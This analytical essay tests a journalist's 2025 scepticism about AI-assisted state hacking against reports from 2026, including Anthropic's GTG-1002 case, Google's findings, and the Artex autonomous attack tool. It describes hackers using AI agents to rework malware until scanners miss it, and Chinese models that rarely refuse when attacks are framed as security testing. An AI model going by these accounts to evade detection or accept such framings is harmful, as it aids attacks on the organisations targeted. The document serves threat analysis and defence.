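Indicators could have shown that the attacks took place and helped other victims find them, but they would not have revealed how much of the work Claude did, since a standard scanning program leaves much the same traces whether a person or an AI runs it. Anthropic could see the hackers using its model directly, but it published almost nothing that a reader could verify. The Stack held up a report by the security company Volexity as a better example. That report, published in October 2025, gave technical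 details of a group with suspected links to China, but Volexity had to infer the use of LLMs from signs such as the group's nonsensical decisions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more relevant evidence. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up, where the model had made things up, or how often people had to step in. Prompts, code samples and records of failures would have helped, and Anthropic could have published some of them without naming a victim.

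The evidence that the group worked for China is also incomplete. Klein and Graham cited its network infrastructure, its targets, and its work schedule, which matched Chinese office hours and holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. The Chinese foreign ministry denied that China supports hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in private, and suspected that they wanted attention. Graham said they used an American model because American models were the best.

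Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it favoured, including limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Graham recommended in the same testimony. Meta also had an interest, because it published open models.

### Speed and scale

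Tom Uren was harder to dismiss as a promoter of AI, having co-hosted the podcast episode "Why AI in malware is lame" days earlier. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Uren (2025) took Anthropic's case seriously. He saw a real benefit in speed and scale, and was surprised by how much scepticism the report met. To him the operation looked like a research project on using AI for espionage, in which researchers would naturally start with free tools and the innovation was the framework.

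Uren also said that Claude's mistakes matter less to hackers with many targets. A ransomware gang, or a state that steals trade secrets from hundreds of companies, can bungle one target and move on to the next. A Western agency trying to spy on Vladimir Putin has only one target and can't risk a mistake. Uren therefore expected China and North Korea to adopt automated hacking first.

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* took a similar view of China, where many hacking groups operate like businesses, breaking into a wide range of organisations and selling what they find. It accepted that the tools were unsophisticated but argued that the pace of the operation was new.

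Chris Krebs, who ran CISA before Easterly, was more alarmed. In Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, he called it "chilling" that hackers were probably abusing other companies' models in the same way. He was guessing in November 2025, though later campaigns run with AI agents would give researchers more evidence. Easterly complained about the missing details but still expected attackers to automate the parts of an intrusion that need neither creativity nor deep expertise.

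## How Goodin's reading compares with the evidence of 2026

Goodin wrote about AI as it was in November 2025. Later evidence can show whether his view still held as models improved, but not that he was wrong at the time. Two of his claims are easy to compare with the events of 2026: that AI was not giving hackers new abilities, and that defenders needed nothing new to stop them. He wrote less about scale and the skill an attacker needs, where researchers reported the clearest changes.

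### Google's reports of February and May

The first evidence of the year supported Goodin's reading. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in the last quarter of 2025, groups working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini for most stages of an attack. One Chinese group used it several days a week for help with its code. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters looked up job roles and salaries at defence companies. But Google had not seen any state-backed group gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Goodin had quoted similar words in November from a passage about propaganda, and in February Google applied them to hackers as well.

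Google could also trace more of what hackers did after some requests than it could before. An unidentified group asked Gemini for the email addresses of particular people, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of them in a campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. The group used routine help against real targets, but Google did not report whether that help made the phishing more successful.

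John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thought AI would on average help smaller criminal groups more than state-backed ones. In CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle*, he explained that spies may not want the speed and scale of AI agents if they make an operation easier to notice. None of the state-backed groups had automated large parts of an attack with Gemini, as GTG-1002 had with Claude. Hultquist's view was an expert's judgement, since Google had not measured how much each kind of hacker gained.

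On 11 May Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. This exploit let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular program for managing computer systems. The hackers were criminals who planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the maker and may have stopped them before they started.

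This case is harder to reconcile with Goodin's view than anything in the February report. The pump-manual test gives a mixed result, because nobody had known about the flaw but the criminals might have been able to find it without AI. Google inferred AI's role from the code, which had a textbook layout, long explanatory notes and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. However, Google pointed out that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that LLMs notice more readily than older automated tools do.

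The same report described state-backed groups that looked for flaws with less evident success. A Chinese group asked Gemini to search router software for flaws, but Google did not report that it found any. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This was a gain in scale, as Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Hackers with suspected links to Russia used an LLM to disguise their malware with harmless code. In one program, this code checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

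Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a similar case from the first half of the year. Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used AI to improve an already public exploit so that it could scan for vulnerable websites in bulk.

### Counting techniques

Threat reports tend to describe the most striking cases, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques, and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

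Verizon, the American telecoms company, included some of Anthropic's results in its 2026 breach report. Verizon gave the median as 15 and reported that techniques with little or no precedent made up less than 2.5 per cent of observations.

Those figures support Goodin on novelty, since hackers overwhelmingly asked for help with things other hackers had done before. But the method is poor at detecting anything new, because every observation went into an existing category of the catalogue, and none of the categories covered an AI agent that runs an attack from start to finish. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used only 30 techniques and several low-scoring accounts had used more. Anthropic judged the group dangerous because of how it combined the techniques.

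On skill, Guru and colleagues remarked that five years earlier, a range of 16 techniques might have pointed to a mature, well-funded team. That may be true, but asking a chatbot about a technique is easier than carrying it out on a victim's network. Of the accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another after a break-in.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The company devised the score itself, and Guru and colleagues accepted that better detection may explain part of the increase.

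The data on AI misuse in Verizon's report came from Anthropic, so the report is not independent confirmation. The data cover only Claude, and only accounts about which Anthropic had enough detail. The published totals combine state-backed hackers with criminals, so they can't show which group used AI more inventively.

### Expert spies with an AI assistant

In August *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026), a report from the security company Bitdefender, described a spying operation against governments in Central Asia and linked it to China with medium confidence. The group had seven programs, written in four languages, for controlling victims' computers remotely. Five of the programs were new to researchers.

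Bitdefender thought, also with medium confidence, that expert programmers had built these tools and used AI to work faster. Its evidence was leftover test code and placeholder encryption keys, and two programs in different languages with very similar designs. Programmers in a hurry can leave such traces without AI. The phishing documents were clearer evidence, as two of them were obviously AI-generated.

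This largely fits Goodin's reading. Zugec wrote that malware of this quality "remains firmly the work of human professionals". He contrasted it with tools that another espionage group, APT36, had built mostly with AI. Bitdefender had called those tools an "optimization of the mediocre".

Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, thought the case mattered more than that. It was the first he had seen with convincing evidence that a competent espionage group was making AI part of its normal work. When researchers expose a group's tools, the group has to write new ones, which used to set it back significantly. Uren expected SilkParasite to recover quickly with AI's help. If he is right, AI can make exposure a weaker defence by speeding up routine work, even without any new kind of attack. This is a prediction, though, and Bitdefender had not measured how long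 the group took to write anything.

The case also adds to Hultquist's argument by showing how spies who avoid noisy automation can still benefit from AI. The group put its effort into a wider set of tools that were harder to find and to connect with one another. It was not using AI to attack as many victims as possible, since Bitdefender counted about 65 infections at most.

### Anthropic and the skill gap

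*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) described a campaign that matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed group. The hackers used AI at every stage. They stole email from at least eight organisations, the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

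CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure was for organisations targeted, including some that appeared only in the hackers' planning or reconnaissance.

During the campaign, the group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, then change the malware until the products no longer recognised it. In November Goodin had dismissed the five samples in Google's report partly because simple scanners could catch them. Such scanners are less useful against a group that can replace a recognised file automatically. As Hutchins had pointed out, hackers were disguising their code automatically long before LLMs, so the gain is in speed and labour. Anthropic didn't publish how long the changes took, and wrote that attackers could outpace defenders "at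 least in theory".

Outsiders could check more of this account than of the one about GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi, in July. Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic also claimed more broadly that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals, so investigators could no longer assume that a sophisticated attack came from a government. Most of the evidence was about people who don't work for a government. A lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

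These cases don't establish that the gap has closed. Anthropic chose its most notable investigations and warned that they were not typical. It could not compare what these people did with what they would have managed without AI, and some of them were probably capable already. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and the activist had built specialised software for finding stolen keys, though it is unclear how much of that was Claude's work. Even if the claim is right, it means other hackers have caught up with state-backed ones, who may have gained little from AI.

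Anthropic largely agreed with Goodin about novelty. None of the operations depended on an "entirely novel technique", and the company thought AI had mainly changed the economics of attacks. It also described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These findings are compatible because hackers can exploit a new flaw with an old technique. But defenders can't install a fix that doesn't exist, so a steady supply of new flaws would be a serious change even if every technique were familiar.

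It isn't clear that this group was state-backed. Anthropic called the group's work espionage and noted that the hackers collected documents of interest to the Chinese state, but did not claim that the government directed them. The hackers also concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for a team spying on foreign governments.

### Artex

By autumn 2026, hackers had Artex, a ready-made attack tool that could run on almost any model. A Chinese security engineer had released it in July, saying it was meant for companies to test their own defences. The user sets a goal and a team of AI agents tries to reach it.

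The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated 13 November, reported attacks on many industries since at least August. Some attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that people with minimal expertise could use Artex to run complex attacks on several targets at once.

Most of the hackers' copies of Artex that investigators examined ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. These models were fairly cheap and had no noticeable guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. In early 2025 it was unclear whether weak models or guardrails were limiting hackers. Hackers using Artex were able to do real damage with an affordable model that rarely refused.

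Both state-backed groups and criminals used the tool, and TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) described victims of each. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported further cases in December, based on what officials told The New York Times.

| Victims | Suspected attackers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government | access to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers |
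| South Korean financial institutions | criminals after money | theft of personal data on about 67,000 people |
| Barracuda, a security company | criminals after money | replacement of all customer credentials |
| The CIA, the FBI and the US Agriculture Department | most likely hackers tied to China | unclear |

In November 2025, Goodin accused companies including ConnectWise of exaggerating the danger of AI. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attack involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failures in a single day. Most of Storm-0940's attempts to break into organisations failed, but it still gained lasting, privileged access at many of them. Goodin missed this pattern by emphasising GTG-1002's low success rate.

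Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named other users of Artex, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. It also listed a criminal group, Storm-3358. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) had already reported that this group began using Artex against the financial sector in October. Microsoft found that all of these groups were speeding up work they already did, which is consistent with Goodin's reading. In a passage that Greig quoted, the company wrote that Artex "does not introduce new attack techniques".

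Goodin's claim that defenders needed nothing new is only partly true of Artex. Ordinary precautions would have made several of the attacks harder. The South Korean institutions had weak security, including missing multi-factor authentication, and Barracuda had failed to cancel a former supplier's credential. Artex is also conspicuous, so it may well set off existing alarms. But the FBI warned that defenders have little time to react before the attackers reach their goal. A company that relies on an employee to investigate each alert may need a faster way to respond.

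Hultquist had thought the noise might put spies off. Joe Lin, the head of an American company that develops hacking tools, similarly said that Artex's users give up stealth and depth for speed. Chinese groups used it anyway. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told The New York Times that these groups are often among the first to adopt a better tool. This fits Uren's November 2025 prediction that China and North Korea would take up automated hacking first.

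The breaches at the CIA and FBI might be the most serious, but there is little public evidence about them. Constantin reported that officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. The officials had not established how significant the breaches were, and they attributed them to China as the most likely culprit.

North Korean groups were also using AI for older kinds of work. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) described groups at different stages of adoption. Three used AI throughout their workflow, according to IntelFusions' summary of the findings, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Onyx Sleet had made over 100 phishing documents tailored to its targets, dozens of them within minutes. People still directed the operations, but AI let them work faster and on a larger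 scale, as in most of the year's evidence on state-backed groups.

### Goodin's own work in 2026

On 7 May, Goodin reported in Ars Technica that Mozilla had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. He began the article with the scepticism that such claims usually meet.

The article was about Mozilla looking for flaws in its own product, which is defensive work, so it doesn't by itself show that Goodin had changed his mind about state-backed hackers. He could accept that Mythos was very good at finding flaws and still doubt that hackers were getting similar help from the models they could use. Anthropic's September report fits that position, because none of its hacking cases involved a Mythos-class model. But Firefox's source code is public, so a hacker with an equally capable model could search it too. Four days after Goodin's article, Google announced that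 criminals had apparently used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for another program.

Goodin's latest known article on state-backed hackers' use of AI covers GTG-1002 and is dated 14 November 2025, eight months before the release of Artex.
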